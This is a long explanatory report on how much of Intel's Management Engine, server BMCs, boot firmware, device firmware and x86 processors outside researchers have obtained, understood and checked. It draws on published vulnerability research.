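Intel introduced the engine in 2005 so that IT departments could repair and control office computers over the network, a feature it calls Active Management Technology (AMT). According to Skochinsky and Corna, the first version was part of a network chip, and Intel moved the engine into the chipset a year later. Over time, Intel added unrelated jobs such as fan control, clock settings, an anti-theft lock and a built-in TPM. Skochinsky considers this logical, because many of these jobs benefit from a separate processor and Intel already had one. He also thinks it unlikely that Intel built the engine as a backdoor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), but this is a judgement about motives, not a finding from the code.

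Analysts had to redo part of their work with each generation of the engine because its processor and operating system changed. Versions 1 to 5 used a processor design called ARC, and versions 6 to 10 used a later ARC design with a different instruction set. Version 11, from 2015, switched to the x86 instructions of ordinary PCs. Some engines for Intel's low-power Atom chips used a design called SPARC. The operating system changed from ThreadX, a commercial system for small devices, to a modified version of MINIX.

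In version 11, the boot ROM checks and starts a small loader called RBE. The loader checks the kernel, a shared library and a module called BUP ("bring-up"). BUP sets up the clocks and power management, starts the main processor and then launches the other modules, including drivers, network services and AMT. Sklyarov lists 55 modules in his collection of version 11 firmware, though any single edition may not have all of them.

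According to Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a PC with a chipset of this generation cannot start without valid engine firmware. Somewhat older PCs start without it but may shut down after 30 minutes. The engine also supplies firmware to the chipset's smaller controllers, so it has to run before they do.

The disagreement over how much of the computer the engine can reach has continued. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) describes the engine's access to memory and to hardware containing user data as unrestricted. Intel (2020) says that properly configuring VT-d, a feature that limits which memory a device can reach, prevents a compromised engine from misusing main memory. An inspector who relies on that protection would have to check the configuration on each machine.

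### The first maps, 2014

Researchers at the security company Invisible Things Lab ran their own code on an early version of the engine in 2009, and Vassilios Ververis tested AMT over the network in 2010. In *Intel ME Secrets* (2014), Igor Skochinsky, who helps develop the disassembler IDA, worked out how Intel divides the firmware into partitions and modules. He used patents, drivers, firmware updates and Intel's firmware kits. The kits were meant only for computer makers, but some makers had left them on public download servers.

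Two gaps remained. Many modules call routines in the boot ROM, which he could not read, but he found a copy of the ROM code in a pre-release firmware image. Intel had included it to work around bugs in early chips. He also could not decompress BUP and the kernel without the dictionary in Intel's hardware.

The engine keeps unpacked code in a reserved part of main memory, so Skochinsky tried to read it there. One attempt left him with a dead motherboard. The others produced garbage, apparently because the memory controller scrambles what it stores. He then found that the server edition of the firmware contained both modules without effective compression. They differed from the desktop versions, but he could now see how they worked.

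Skochinsky had the code for a module that ran Java programs in an unfamiliar format, but he spent a long time decoding the format because he thought Intel had invented it. An error message in the module eventually led him to the published specification, an ISO standard based on a 2001 proposal. By the end of this work, he understood the engine much better but had not managed to run his own code on it.

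### Unpacking version 11

The move to x86 in version 11 let analysts use their best tools, but Intel also changed the compression tables. In March 2017 Sklyarov could list the modules, their sizes and the hardware each was allowed to use, but he could not read the most important modules.

Some modules used ordinary compression, and analysts identified the operating system from one of them, the file-system module. It contained error messages and a source file name that matched MINIX 3, Andrew Tanenbaum's published operating system. Analysts could now compare parts of the engine with public source code. Two Intel engineers, Hasarfaty and Moyal, later confirmed the connection in *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* (2019), which describes a small kernel based on the MINIX architecture.

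By August 2017, Sklyarov and his colleagues Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy had recovered the tables and released a program that unpacks the firmware. Sklyarov also worked out the file system the engine uses on the flash chip. In December, the team reported that it had the complete compression code for version 11. Anyone could now obtain the newer x86 form of the code that Skochinsky had tried to read from memory three years earlier.

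### me_cleaner and the HAP bit

Other people wanted to get rid of the engine. In September 2016 Trammell Hudson erased the first 4 kilobytes of its firmware on a laptop that used coreboot. The laptop started and was still running hours later. Nicola Corna, an engineering student in Milan, then wrote me_cleaner, a program that removes as much of the firmware as possible.

Corna worked out what he could remove mainly by deleting a partition or module, starting the computer and checking whether it still worked. For versions 6 to 10, he kept only BUP and a small module that seems to hold configuration data, which reduced the firmware from as much as 5 megabytes to 84 kilobytes. BUP had to stay because it turns off the 30-minute timer. For version 11, he had to keep RBE, the kernel, the shared library and BUP, which reduced the firmware from as much as 6.6 megabytes to 330 kilobytes.

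These experiments required little understanding of the code. They established which modules a PC needs to start, but not what those modules do.

Ermolov and Goryachy reached the same four modules by reading the firmware. They had noticed a setting labelled "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in the configuration files of Intel's tools for manufacturers, and a web search linked the name to an NSA programme for trusted computers. When they turned the setting on, the engine stopped responding to the operating system. They traced this to BUP, which initialises the machine as usual when the HAP bit is set, but then waits in a loop instead of launching the remaining modules.

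Their evidence that the engine stays in this state is fairly good. They found no code in RBE, the kernel or the shared library that could leave it, and the engine did not crash when they removed other critical modules. But they had not yet read the real boot ROM and assumed that it matched the pre-release copy. They also saw that HAP mode sets an extra bit in the Boot Guard policy, but could not find out what it does.

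Intel said it had added the setting at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the government programme. It had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it. Skochinsky later found a similar bit for versions 6 to 10, and he and Corna recommend combining the bit with me_cleaner. Owners lose AMT, overclocking, some video protection and parts of SGX, and a failed attempt can leave the computer unable to start.

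HAP mode leaves an inspector much less running code to examine. But the boot ROM and the four remaining modules, which include the engine's kernel, start before everything else. A fault in any of them can undermine HAP mode, and Ermolov and Goryachy soon found one in the BUP module.

### Running their own code

In *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* (2017), Ermolov and Goryachy explain that the engine's bring-up module (BUP) mishandled an unsigned configuration file, which let them run their own code on the engine. They reported the flaw to Intel in June 2017, and Intel published a fix in November. The flaw affected Intel's sixth to eighth generations of Core processors and several lines of server and Atom chips. High Assurance Platform (HAP) mode gave no protection, because BUP still runs in it.

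This access also let them turn on the hardware debugger and observe the engine while it ran. They copied the boot ROM as well, so researchers no longer had to rely on the pre-release version. Researchers later used the same kind of access on Goldmont processors to obtain the microcode.

The inspection influenced Intel's design. The researchers had criticised the engine for letting a process create another process with more privileges than its own. Hasarfaty and Moyal report that from version 12 on, BUP can no longer create processes or use the root keys. The researchers had also exploited a piece of data that Intel has since moved into read-only memory. These changes improve security, but they also mean that findings about BUP in version 11 may not apply to version 12.

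Anyone who could rewrite the flash chip could undo Intel's fix by restoring the old firmware, which the boot ROM still accepted. Intel later added a hardware feature that blocks such downgrades, but Intel's 2020 paper lists four out of eight chipset families without it, including one used in Xeon servers. Machines with those chipsets remain vulnerable, so researchers can still use them to study the engine from the inside.

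### From the boot ROM to the root keys

The next major flaw was in how the engine starts. After a reset, the unit that protects its private memory stays off for several hundred microseconds, until the boot ROM turns it on. During that time, some other controllers in the chipset can read or change the memory. Intel disclosed the flaw in May 2019 as CVE-2019-0090. An outside partner of Intel had reported it before Positive Technologies did, according to TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn*.

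In March 2020, Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* reported that most Intel chipsets of the previous five years had the flaw. Intel replied that newer platforms, starting with Ice Lake, had a hardware fix and that firmware updates blocked the known attacks on older ones. Both positions can be true, because nobody can change the ROM in an old chipset, but other firmware can close the routes to it that Intel knows about. Intel also noted that the researchers' test machine had not gone through "End of Manufacturing", the last factory step, in which the maker locks the settings.

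The researchers used the flaw to copy the boot ROM of a Cannon Lake chipset, which uses version 12 of the engine. They had also hoped to get the engine's secret keys, but the method was too unreliable. The keys would still have been encrypted with what Positive Technologies calls the Fuse Encryption Key, a hardware key that all chipsets in a family share.

In March 2025 Positive Technologies published the Fuse Encryption Keys for two Atom-based processor families, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. The company attributes the weakness to Intel's choice of a less protected mode for this key in the hardware that stores keys. It suspects poor coordination between Intel's hardware and firmware teams, but calls this speculation. Anyone with a family's key and the fuse contents of a particular chip can calculate that chip's root keys for any firmware version, so an update cannot restore the protection.

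The keys add little to the understanding of the firmware, most of which was never encrypted. They matter more when a remote party needs to verify the engine, which uses keys of this kind to show that it is genuine and runs Intel's firmware. Anyone who has the keys could imitate the engine.

Positive Technologies also describes the Intel Debug Launch Module, which would have access to the fuse keys and which it calls "a real backdoor". Gehler and colleagues confirm that the boot ROM loads this module if it is on the flash chip. Intel does not include the module in the firmware it sends to computer makers, and Positive Technologies has never seen a copy. Its description is therefore an inference about what Intel's engineers could do, and there is no evidence that they have used the module on customers' machines. Still, an inspection of a machine's firmware would not cover a signed module that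 Intel could add later.

Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) denies that these results reveal a new danger. The company says it has already dealt with all the flaws involved, which researchers reported between 2017 and 2021. It adds that the researchers had physical access to machines without the latest firmware, and that the maker of their Apollo Lake system had skipped the End of Manufacturing locking step. According to Positive Technologies' *PT researcher discovers a new exploitation vector for previously known vulnerabilities*, Intel refused to take further measures, even though these chips remain in car electronics, e-readers and small PCs. Ermolov says local access is enough, without any soldering. Owners can use CHIPSEC, a free tool from Intel, to check whether the maker completed the locking step.

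On 31 March 2026 Ermolov claimed to have obtained another key, the Global Wrapping Key, from a Gemini Lake machine. It decrypts the device's own SGX key, so it is part of the main processor's security, not the engine's firmware. Intel (2026) replied a week later that the work appeared to extend research it had already addressed, and that the issue affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. It still gave the finding its own vulnerability number and credited Ermolov in a revision of an advisory first issued for an older flaw (Intel, 2022). The advisory offers no further fixes for these chips.

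When Ermolov reported extracting an SGX key in 2024, Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted and that he would have to break the encryption to misuse it. If the 2026 claim is correct, he found the key needed to decrypt it about 19 months later. Similarly, *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (2020) quotes the researchers' view that the Fuse Encryption Key still protected the chipset's secrets, but five years later they published that key for two families. Encryption delayed outsiders in both cases, but an inspector should not assume that it will keep a layer closed for the life of the machine.

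### Why newer engines have produced less news

All this deep access was on older hardware. In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) writes for Intel that researchers have broken fundamental protections on other companies' platforms but that "no such issues have been discovered externally on Intel's latest platforms". The protections he refers to are the isolation of protected virtual machines, cryptographic boundaries and system management mode. He does not name the Management Engine, though its keys arguably count as a cryptographic boundary.

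This is probably partly because the newer designs are stronger. Intel fixed CVE-2019-0090 in hardware, reduced BUP's privileges and added several defences against the techniques outsiders had used. Bryant also mentions formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design has certain properties. These are good reasons to expect fewer flaws.

But outsiders also have less access. According to Intel's 2024 reply, the unlocked debugging state is limited to four Atom-based platforms: Denverton, Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh. Without such access, researchers can read the firmware files but have trouble observing the hardware. A lack of reported flaws is strong evidence of security only when researchers have been able to look properly. Suppose a new platform had ten serious flaws and outsiders had a 5% chance of finding each one. They would find none 60% of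 the time. If better access raised that chance to 50%, they would find none only about once in a thousand times.

Bryant's own figures suggest that access matters. Intel fixed 21 hardware flaws in 2024, and its own researchers had found all of them, though outsiders might have found some later. Intel's *IPAS* (2020) reports that the company found 87% of the engine flaws it addressed in 2019. Intel's staff have the source code, the design documents and unlocked chips, so their success also suggests that outsiders are held back by lacking them.

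Intel is still reporting flaws in the engine's firmware. It published three in February 2026, two of them in the kernel. Two of the three could let someone on the network disrupt the remote-management features without logging in. In August, Intel published another flaw, which could let privileged software on the main processor alter data. It affected versions 11 to 20 and several server editions. Intel credits its own employees with finding all four.

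The August flaw shows that obtaining the code and understanding much of it was not the same as checking it for flaws. Outsiders have been able to unpack all of the ordinary code of version 11 since 2017. Unless a later update introduced the flaw into that version, both they and Intel had more than eight years to find it.

AMD's processors have a comparable component, the Platform Security Processor, now called the AMD Secure Processor. This small Arm processor inside the main chip also helps start the machine. In October 2025 Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, a flaw in the way this processor sets up a table that protects the memory of virtual machines. A server's operator could corrupt the table during startup and defeat the protection. Bryant, writing as a competitor of AMD, counts ten hardware flaws that outsiders have found in AMD's newest platforms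 since early 2023, compared with one in Intel's. AMD's designs may be weaker, or researchers may have better access to them, as they did to its microcode after EntrySign. Outsiders have tested one important property of AMD's security processor, but we can't infer from the flaw how much of the firmware anyone has read.

### The work so far

Six people produced most of the findings about the engine described here: Skochinsky, Corna, Hudson, Sklyarov, Ermolov and Goryachy. The work spans about 12 years, from Skochinsky's maps to the Global Wrapping Key. Others also contributed. Ermolov and Goryachy thank helpers who did not want to be named, and many users tested me_cleaner.

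None of the researchers has published a count of hours. Ermolov and Goryachy thank their employer for letting them spend part of their working time on the engine. If the three researchers at Positive Technologies each gave it half their time for two years, unpacking version 11 and getting inside it took about three person-years. That would be a modest amount of work for a government or a large company. Later results came more slowly. Ermolov told TechTarget that the team began studying the engine's memory guard in 2018, two years before it announced what the flaw could do. By the time of an earlier claim about SGX, he had spent around seven years on the protected areas of Intel's processors, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

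The table covers what outsiders have published about each generation.

| Generation | Obtained | Understood | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1–5 (2005–2008) | Firmware, with no unknown compression | Enough to run outside code in 2009 | AMT's behaviour over the network, in part |
| Versions 6–10 (2008–2015) | Most modules; server editions of BUP and the kernel; a pre-release copy of the boot ROM | Layout, startup and some applications | Which modules a PC needs to start |
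| Version 11 (from 2015) | Boot ROM and nearly all modules | Startup, file system and HAP mode; no full public account of all 55 modules | Several properties, but outsiders did not report the flaw fixed in August 2026 |
| Engines in Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake | Firmware, fuse contents and family keys | Startup and handling of keys | Protection of the root keys, which failed |
| Version 12 | Firmware files and boot ROM | Startup and security design, largely from Intel's descriptions | Protection of private memory after a reset, which failed |
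| Versions 13–20 | Firmware files; apparently no published boot ROM | Security design of versions 14–16, from Intel's descriptions | The reset flaw is absent from versions 13–15, according to Intel; no comparable outside check |

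## How much server-management and device firmware has been examined?

The Management Engine is one company's design, so a handful of people could map much of it by working on it repeatedly over 12 years. Server-management and device firmware comes from dozens of companies, each with many versions. Most of it is easier to obtain than microcode because vendors offer updates for download. The amount outsiders have examined depends mainly on the time and equipment they had for each version.

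### The controller's routes into the server

Moore describes five kinds of connection between a baseboard management controller (BMC) and the server it manages. Three let software on the server control the BMC, and two let the BMC control the server. Neither side has to prove its identity to the other.

Some of these connections are built into the chip. Several vendors use BMC chips made by ASPEED, whose AST2400 and AST2500 models have four bridges that let the server read and write all of the BMC's memory. The bridges are on by default, but the BMC's firmware can switch each of them off. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the chip's model number whether a BMC is isolated from its server, and has to check whether each firmware version switches the bridges off.

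Moore compiled 1,294 distinct management commands that affect the server in some way, from 19 vendors. His inventory has 1,498 entries because some commands appear in more than one product generation. Of these entries, 252 give access to the server's processor, memory or boot firmware, and another 405 change settings such as the boot order and the boot firmware's passwords. The command families that give the deepest access to the hardware are vendors' own extensions, so the public standard for server management, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), does not describe them. An inspector has to read the code behind each of these commands to find out whether a BMC can alter the server's memory.

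### AMI's code in many brands

Fewer companies supply BMC software than sell servers. AMI sells the MegaRAC BMC package, and SecurityWeek lists Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies whose devices contain AMI's BMC technology. Shared code leaves inspectors with less to examine, but a fault in it affects every brand that uses it. After AMI fixes the fault, each brand has to release its own update.

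Outsiders have had some of AMI's source code for years because attackers stole it from Gigabyte, one of AMI's partners, and put it online. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, describes in *BMC&C* how it found the archive in August 2022 and searched the code for flaws in case criminals were doing the same. It first reported five flaws, then two more in July 2023. One of those two let a remote user pass as the server itself, which some BMCs trust without a password. Eclypsium says an analyst could have found the same flaws by decompiling the firmware.

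In March 2025 Eclypsium published another flaw in the same interface, CVE-2024-54085, with a similar effect. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that the team found it while building on its 2023 discovery. AMI's patch had fixed the earlier flaw. Several components meet at that point in the code, and Eclypsium could not determine whether the patch was incomplete or a change elsewhere had caused the new flaw. On 25 June 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

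Eclypsium had AMI's source code and knew which check had failed in 2023, but did not publish the second flaw until 20 months after the first. It is unclear how long the second flaw had existed by then. Eclypsium's evidence varied by device. It tested two firmware versions of an HPE server both on the physical machine and in an emulator, tested an Asus server only in an emulator, and only read the code for an ASRock Rack device. Reading the code can establish that a fault is in the firmware, but only a test on the physical machine shows that nothing else in the product prevents the fault from being exploited.

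### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

A BMC should accept new firmware only if the maker has signed it. On many Supermicro boards, the firmware image contains a table listing the regions the signature covers. NVIDIA's security researchers found that the BMC used whatever table came with the image, so someone who altered an image could also change which regions the BMC checked. Supermicro disclosed this flaw in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237 and added restrictions on the table.

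Binarly, another firmware security company, got past the repair and found a similar flaw in a different group of Supermicro products (*Check Your BMC Firmware Twice*, 2025). Supermicro repaired both problems in September 2025. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly then got past both new repairs. In one product, the second repair had removed the checks that the first had added. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026.

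Ivanov reviewed the new code and considers these flaws fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro still uses the same signing keys. And on one of the two boards he studied, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the older ones ran in a more protected environment. Someone who already controls the BMC might therefore be able to bypass the new checks.

A vendor's patch shows that somebody examined the reported fault, but it is weak evidence that anyone examined the rest of the function containing it, even when that function decides which software the BMC will run. A close examination of one board's firmware is also weak evidence about another's. Binarly found three designs for the signature check across Supermicro's products. One of them hard-codes the list of regions and so avoids this type of flaw, but on the board that used it, Supermicro had not enabled the chip's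 hardware protection against unsigned firmware. Binarly could run its own software on that BMC by rewriting the flash chip directly.

Other researchers found different kinds of fault in BMCs. NVIDIA reports that its researchers identified 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and built working exploits for nine. Supermicro credits a team at CoreWeave, a cloud company, with finding that an administrator could run unintended commands through the BMC's email settings. It lists 23 affected boards.

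### Moore's study, stage by stage

In August 2026 HD Moore, who heads the security company runZero, presented what is probably the broadest published examination of BMC firmware. He had AI models do much of the reading. In each pass, the models recorded possible faults, called leads, and tried to refute them. Surviving leads went on to emulation, then tests on real hardware, then measurements across the internet. He started with 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and covered fewer at each later stage.

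| Stage | What he completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | 168 full file systems | 60% of versions or 45% of files |
| Decompiling | 1,897 modules in 83 sets | 29% of versions, if each set is one version |
| Emulating single programs | 69 file systems | 41% of the file systems |
| Booting the shipped image | 6 images from four vendors | 2% of versions |
| Testing physical servers | 9 servers of five models | 2 of 40 vendors |
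| Unblocking leads after triage | 40 of 313 leads | 13% |

The first row has two percentages because Moore does not say whether the 168 is a count of firmware versions or of the 374 files they came in.

Analysts can still inspect some firmware images that yield no file system. Moore divides these images into three classes. Products from companies such as APC, Eaton and Moxa use small operating systems, or none at all, so they have no Linux file system to extract. HPE's firmware is a single large program. Analysts can decompile both kinds directly, and Moore confirmed nine findings in Eaton's products and eight in HPE's. Only the third class, firmware for Huawei's older BMCs, can't be analyzed this way. It is encrypted, and the key is in a security chip on the board, so nobody can decrypt the download without that hardware.

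Encryption does not always prevent examination. On Supermicro's X10 boards, the configuration file has four layers of encryption and packaging, but the firmware that reads the file contains every key needed to open it. HPE began encrypting the firmware files for its iLO 5 controller, according to runZero. Researchers who studied the new encryption still found a memory error in the controller, CVE-2021-29202.

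Limited computing power partly explains the losses at the decompiling stage. One HPE image needed 48 gigabytes of memory to analyse. Moore ran that analysis 24 times, and all 24 runs appear in the log as complete, although 14 ran out of memory. Measuring coverage from the log would therefore count those 14 as successes. Decompiled code must also still be understood, and Moore does not report how much of the code in the 1,897 modules any human or AI can explain.

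Emulation excludes more firmware because firmware depends on particular hardware. OpenBMC boots completely in an emulator, but HPE's operating system does not boot at all, and for one of Supermicro's software suppliers only individual programs would run. When firmware would not boot, Moore had to read the code and test a real machine. He had physical servers from only two vendors, but his 123 confirmed findings cover 31, so many of them must rest on decompiled code, emulation or the responses of devices on a network.

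Most of the leads that Moore triaged were also blocked. The firmware audits produced 620 leads, and he set aside 210 that already had an answer, such as default passwords and vulnerabilities that others had reported. In a separate count two days later, he had triaged 313 leads, and 273 of them (87%) were still blocked. He does not give the reasons, but missing equipment is a likely one, since it is hard to confirm or refute a lead about a product that nobody in the project owns. Only 43 of the 313 were rated critical or high, but a lower rating doesn't mean that a lead is false.

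These counts come from different dates, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how many leads were wrong. Many were wrong, and Moore has 396 write-ups of failed experiments. In one case, web session identifiers looked predictable until he found that they came from the chip's hardware random-number generator. He lists five mistaken leads like this. According to his other presentation of the work, three of the five had already become draft advisories and two had gone to a vendor, with caveats.

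The study also missed faults. Moore reviewed compiled code for known vulnerabilities in the third-party components that vendors include, and found none. An outside set of tools then found nine candidates in the same firmware, seven of them of this kind. If even some of the seven are real, his recall for such flaws was close to zero, despite good results elsewhere. He also wrote four sets of tests that sent malformed input to the BMCs before login. None caused a crash, although he found overflows that could be triggered before login by other means. A clean result from one method is therefore poor evidence that a BMC has no such fault.

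Before Moore's study, known faults and weak settings let an attacker without a password take over 2% of the management devices he measured on the public internet. With his findings included, the figure was 23%. In a sample from companies' internal networks, it rose from 8% to 29%. Most of the vulnerable devices had been vulnerable before the study. Moore rates 23 of his 123 findings critical or high, and he has reserved 35 vulnerability numbers. Outsiders can't yet check most of this, because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withholds the details until vendors have had time to respond. Moore's company also sells a product that detects such devices, though he released the scanner behind these numbers for anyone to run.

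Moore's models generated 161 million of the project's 38 billion tokens, and the rest was context that they read repeatedly. A larger token budget would help with decompiling and analysis, but the project would still lack servers from the other 38 vendors.

### Does published source change this?

OpenBMC gives a partial answer, because its code is public and several large companies use it. Analysts can understand it more easily than a binary blob, because they have the developers' comments and their names for functions and variables, and can run all of the code in an emulator. If publication were enough to get a layer checked, OpenBMC should have few serious faults in its most exposed code.

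Researchers have found several flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source server-management firmware. In 2021, Google researchers found a flaw in how it sets up remote sessions that gave an attacker administrator rights. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Moore counts it as the only protocol-level finding published between 2013 and his own work. In 2026, he also found flaws in how OpenBMC tracks who has logged in. runZero lists OpenBMC among the eight affected implementations, along with closed ones such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC.

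Anyone who reads OpenBMC's code can see that it treats management commands from the server's own operating system as if they came from an administrator. The project offers a filter to limit those commands, but the owner has to turn it on. A company that rents whole servers to strangers would want it on. The developers knew about this behaviour and accepted it, so whether it counts as a fault depends on what the inspector is checking for.

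The IPMI standard is public, but it contains a serious weakness. It requires the BMC to send a value computed from a user's password before the user has authenticated, so an attacker can collect the value and guess passwords offline. Any BMC that follows the standard has this weakness, so checking a BMC against the standard would not reveal it. The current version of the standard dates from 2004, and Dan Farmer published the problem in 2013. In 2026, about 24,000 machines on the public internet still responded this way, 59% of those that answered IPMI requests.

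Dell and H3C, which both build on OpenBMC, have the most findings in Moore's study, with 12 each. This does not show that open BMC code is no safer than closed code, because Moore does not separate faults in the shared code from faults in the companies' additions or in older products. A fair comparison would need inspectors to spend the same time on an open and a closed BMC, which nobody seems to have done.

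The clearest advantage of published source is that anyone can check whether a repair is sufficient after someone finds a fault. The flaw Google reported in 2021 led to five changes in OpenBMC, all of which are public. To judge Supermicro's repairs, Binarly had to take apart the new firmware each time. Published source helps less when companies add their own code to OpenBMC in the products they sell. An inspector of a Dell server, for example, has to establish how its firmware differs from the public version.

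### Boot firmware

The closed code in UEFI boot firmware is also often built on an open-source project, EDK II. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab published PixieFail, a set of nine vulnerabilities in EDK II's code for starting a computer over a network. The source had been public for years, and many makers had copied it into their products.

Closed additions also have faults. Binarly (2026) lists recent UEFI vulnerabilities, mostly memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and notes that there are hundreds more. It also found that most UEFI firmware contains image parsers, which decode picture files. Vendors include them so that customers can change the startup logo. The parsers are written in C, which makes memory errors easy, and Binarly's tests made them crash. They run before the operating system and its defences have loaded.

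Automated scans like Binarly's can cover far more firmware images than people can read. They look for patterns of known faults, so a scan of thousands of images can still miss most faults of a new kind. A scan also doesn't show what an image does. To show that a computer's boot firmware starts only approved operating systems, an inspector would still have to trace every route from power-on to the bootloader, including routes through code that Intel or a firmware company supplied without the source.

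### Graphics processors, disks and network cards

For other devices, outsiders have mostly tested one property on a few models. NVIDIA's graphics processors contain several small controllers with their own firmware. In *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) investigated whether such a card could serve as a secure processor, protected even from a compromised operating system. They obtained firmware for one of the controllers, understood it well enough to change it, and found that an altered version could access all of the computer's main memory. Under some conditions the card could also bypass the hardware that limits which memory a device may use.

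Researchers would have trouble repeating this on a current card. NVIDIA cards released since 2014 run some of this firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it, so outsiders can no longer test altered versions. Since 2018, its cards have also contained a larger controller, the GPU System Processor, which has taken over much of the driver's work from the main processor. NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but that driver loads the controller's firmware as a binary blob of tens of megabytes. An inspector can obtain this file, but nobody seems to have published a full account of it.

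The most informative work on storage-drive firmware is about encryption. Many solid-state drives encrypt everything they store and are supposed to release it only to someone with the password. Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-encrypting deception*, tested this protection on seven models from Crucial and Samsung. They obtained the firmware from update files and through debugging connections on the circuit boards, then worked out how the parts that handle passwords and keys operate. On several models, the password was not needed to compute the encryption key. The drive only compared the password with a stored value, so someone who controlled the firmware could skip the comparison and read the data. Until Microsoft changed the default in 2019, Windows relied on a drive's own encryption if the drive offered it.

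The two researchers could refute the claim of protection without understanding the whole firmware, because one flaw was enough. Confirming the claim for a drive that passed would take much more work, since any other part of the firmware might leak the key. Tests from outside the drive cannot replace that work. *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor* (Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues, 2013) describes altering a hard disk's firmware so that it replaced chosen data as the computer wrote it. The disk slowed down by less than 1%, so an owner who measured only its speed and ordinary behaviour would probably have noticed nothing.

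In *What if you can't trust your network card?* (2011), Duflot, Perez and Morin assumed that a network card's firmware had a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, and asked whether the computer could detect the takeover. They obtained and understood enough of the firmware to know how the card's processor normally behaves. Then they wrote a program for the computer's main processor that watched the card for deviations, and showed that it could detect such attacks. This method doesn't require finding every flaw in advance, but it works only if the card lets the computer observe its processor. It also would not detect a backdoor present in the firmware from the beginning, because the program would treat the backdoor's behaviour as normal.

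Embedded controllers, the small chips that handle a laptop's keyboard, battery and fans, have had less attention. Google publishes the source code for the ones in its Chromebooks, but most other makers supply only binaries. Embedded controller firmware is usually small and has no operating system, like the Eaton and APC images in Moore's collection, so a decompiler can process it directly. The obstacle is the number of different designs. An inspector of a data centre with a few hundred models of disk, network card, power supply and fan controller would have to read each model's firmware separately, and read it again whenever the maker changed it.

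## What can be established about the chip itself?

Anyone who reads firmware assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its documentation describes. An inspector can check this by running instructions and observing the results, or by examining the chip's circuits under a microscope. Testing leaves the chip usable but reveals only the behaviour that the tester triggers. A microscope can show circuits that no test has activated, but exposing them usually destroys the chip.

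### A search through the instruction set

On x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, an instruction is between 1 and 15 bytes long. There are about 1.3 × 10^36 strings of 15 bytes, far too many to try. Trying only the strings that fit the format in the manuals would miss instructions that the manuals leave out. *Breaking the x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) presents Sandsifter, a free program that searches for such undocumented instructions without trying every string.

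Sandsifter starts with 15 zero bytes and has the processor run them. The processor treats only the first two bytes as an instruction, so the program adds one to the second byte and tries again. Whenever a change alters the instruction's length or causes a different error, the program continues from the new last byte. Once it has tried all 256 values of a byte, it goes back to the previous byte. Bytes that only hold a number, such as a constant to add, don't affect the length, so the program passes over them quickly. This reduces the search to about 100 million candidates.

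Sandsifter has to find the length of each instruction, even one that appears in no manual. It places each candidate across the border between two areas of memory and forbids the processor to run code from the second. If the instruction extends past the border, the processor reports an error. Sandsifter then moves the candidate back one byte at a time until that error stops, and the number of bytes before the border is the instruction's length. Other errors distinguish instructions that don't exist from those that need higher privileges, so an ordinary program can detect instructions it isn't allowed to run.

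Domas compared the results with those of a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. He tested nine processors, including models from Intel, AMD, VIA and Transmeta, and found undocumented instructions in all the major ones. Many of those on an Intel Core i7 look harmless. Some seem to duplicate documented instructions, and Intel later listed others as reserved instructions that do nothing. Sandsifter also found a well-known fault that freezes Intel's old Pentium. On a processor that Domas did not name, it found another instruction that apparently lets any program lock up the machine.

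The search also found that nearly all disassemblers, including the widely used IDA, misread certain jump instructions on Intel processors, which is a problem for people who inspect firmware. Domas used this flaw to write a program that looked harmless in an emulator but ran a hidden function on a real processor. Skochinsky and Corna's argument that a binary shows what the hardware executes therefore holds only if the analyst's tools interpret the binary as the hardware does.

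Sandsifter can show that an instruction exists, but not everything the instruction does. It runs each candidate with the registers set to zero, tries few of the possible constants, and skips some instructions, such as system calls, that could disrupt the search. It also can't detect an instruction that the processor rejects because it is switched off.

### Functions that are normally off

In 2018 Domas reported that some VIA C3 processors have a small second core with a different instruction set from the main one. According to his project page, *project:rosenbridge*, a program can use this core to read and write the operating system's protected data. The operating system normally has to enable the core first, but Domas found it already enabled on some machines. He calls it a backdoor, though VIA may have intended it for testing.

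Domas discovered the core by combing through patents, according to Slashdot's *Researcher Finds A Hidden 'God Mode' on Some Old x86 CPUs* (2018). The patents gave him an idea of what to look for, and he then automated a search for the instruction that activates the core, as Hackaday's *Unlocking God Mode on x86 Processors* (2019) describes. On a machine with the core disabled, the same search would probably have found nothing.

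Ermolov, Goryachy and Sklyarov found two undocumented debugging instructions on Intel's Goldmont processors. These instructions can access much more than the microcode. *Custom Processing Unit* (Borrello, Schwarzl and colleagues, 2022) lists the power supply unit, input and output ports and an internal bus that connects the processor's control registers. The instructions work only in Intel's debugging mode, so a search on an ordinary Goldmont machine would probably classify them as non-existent.

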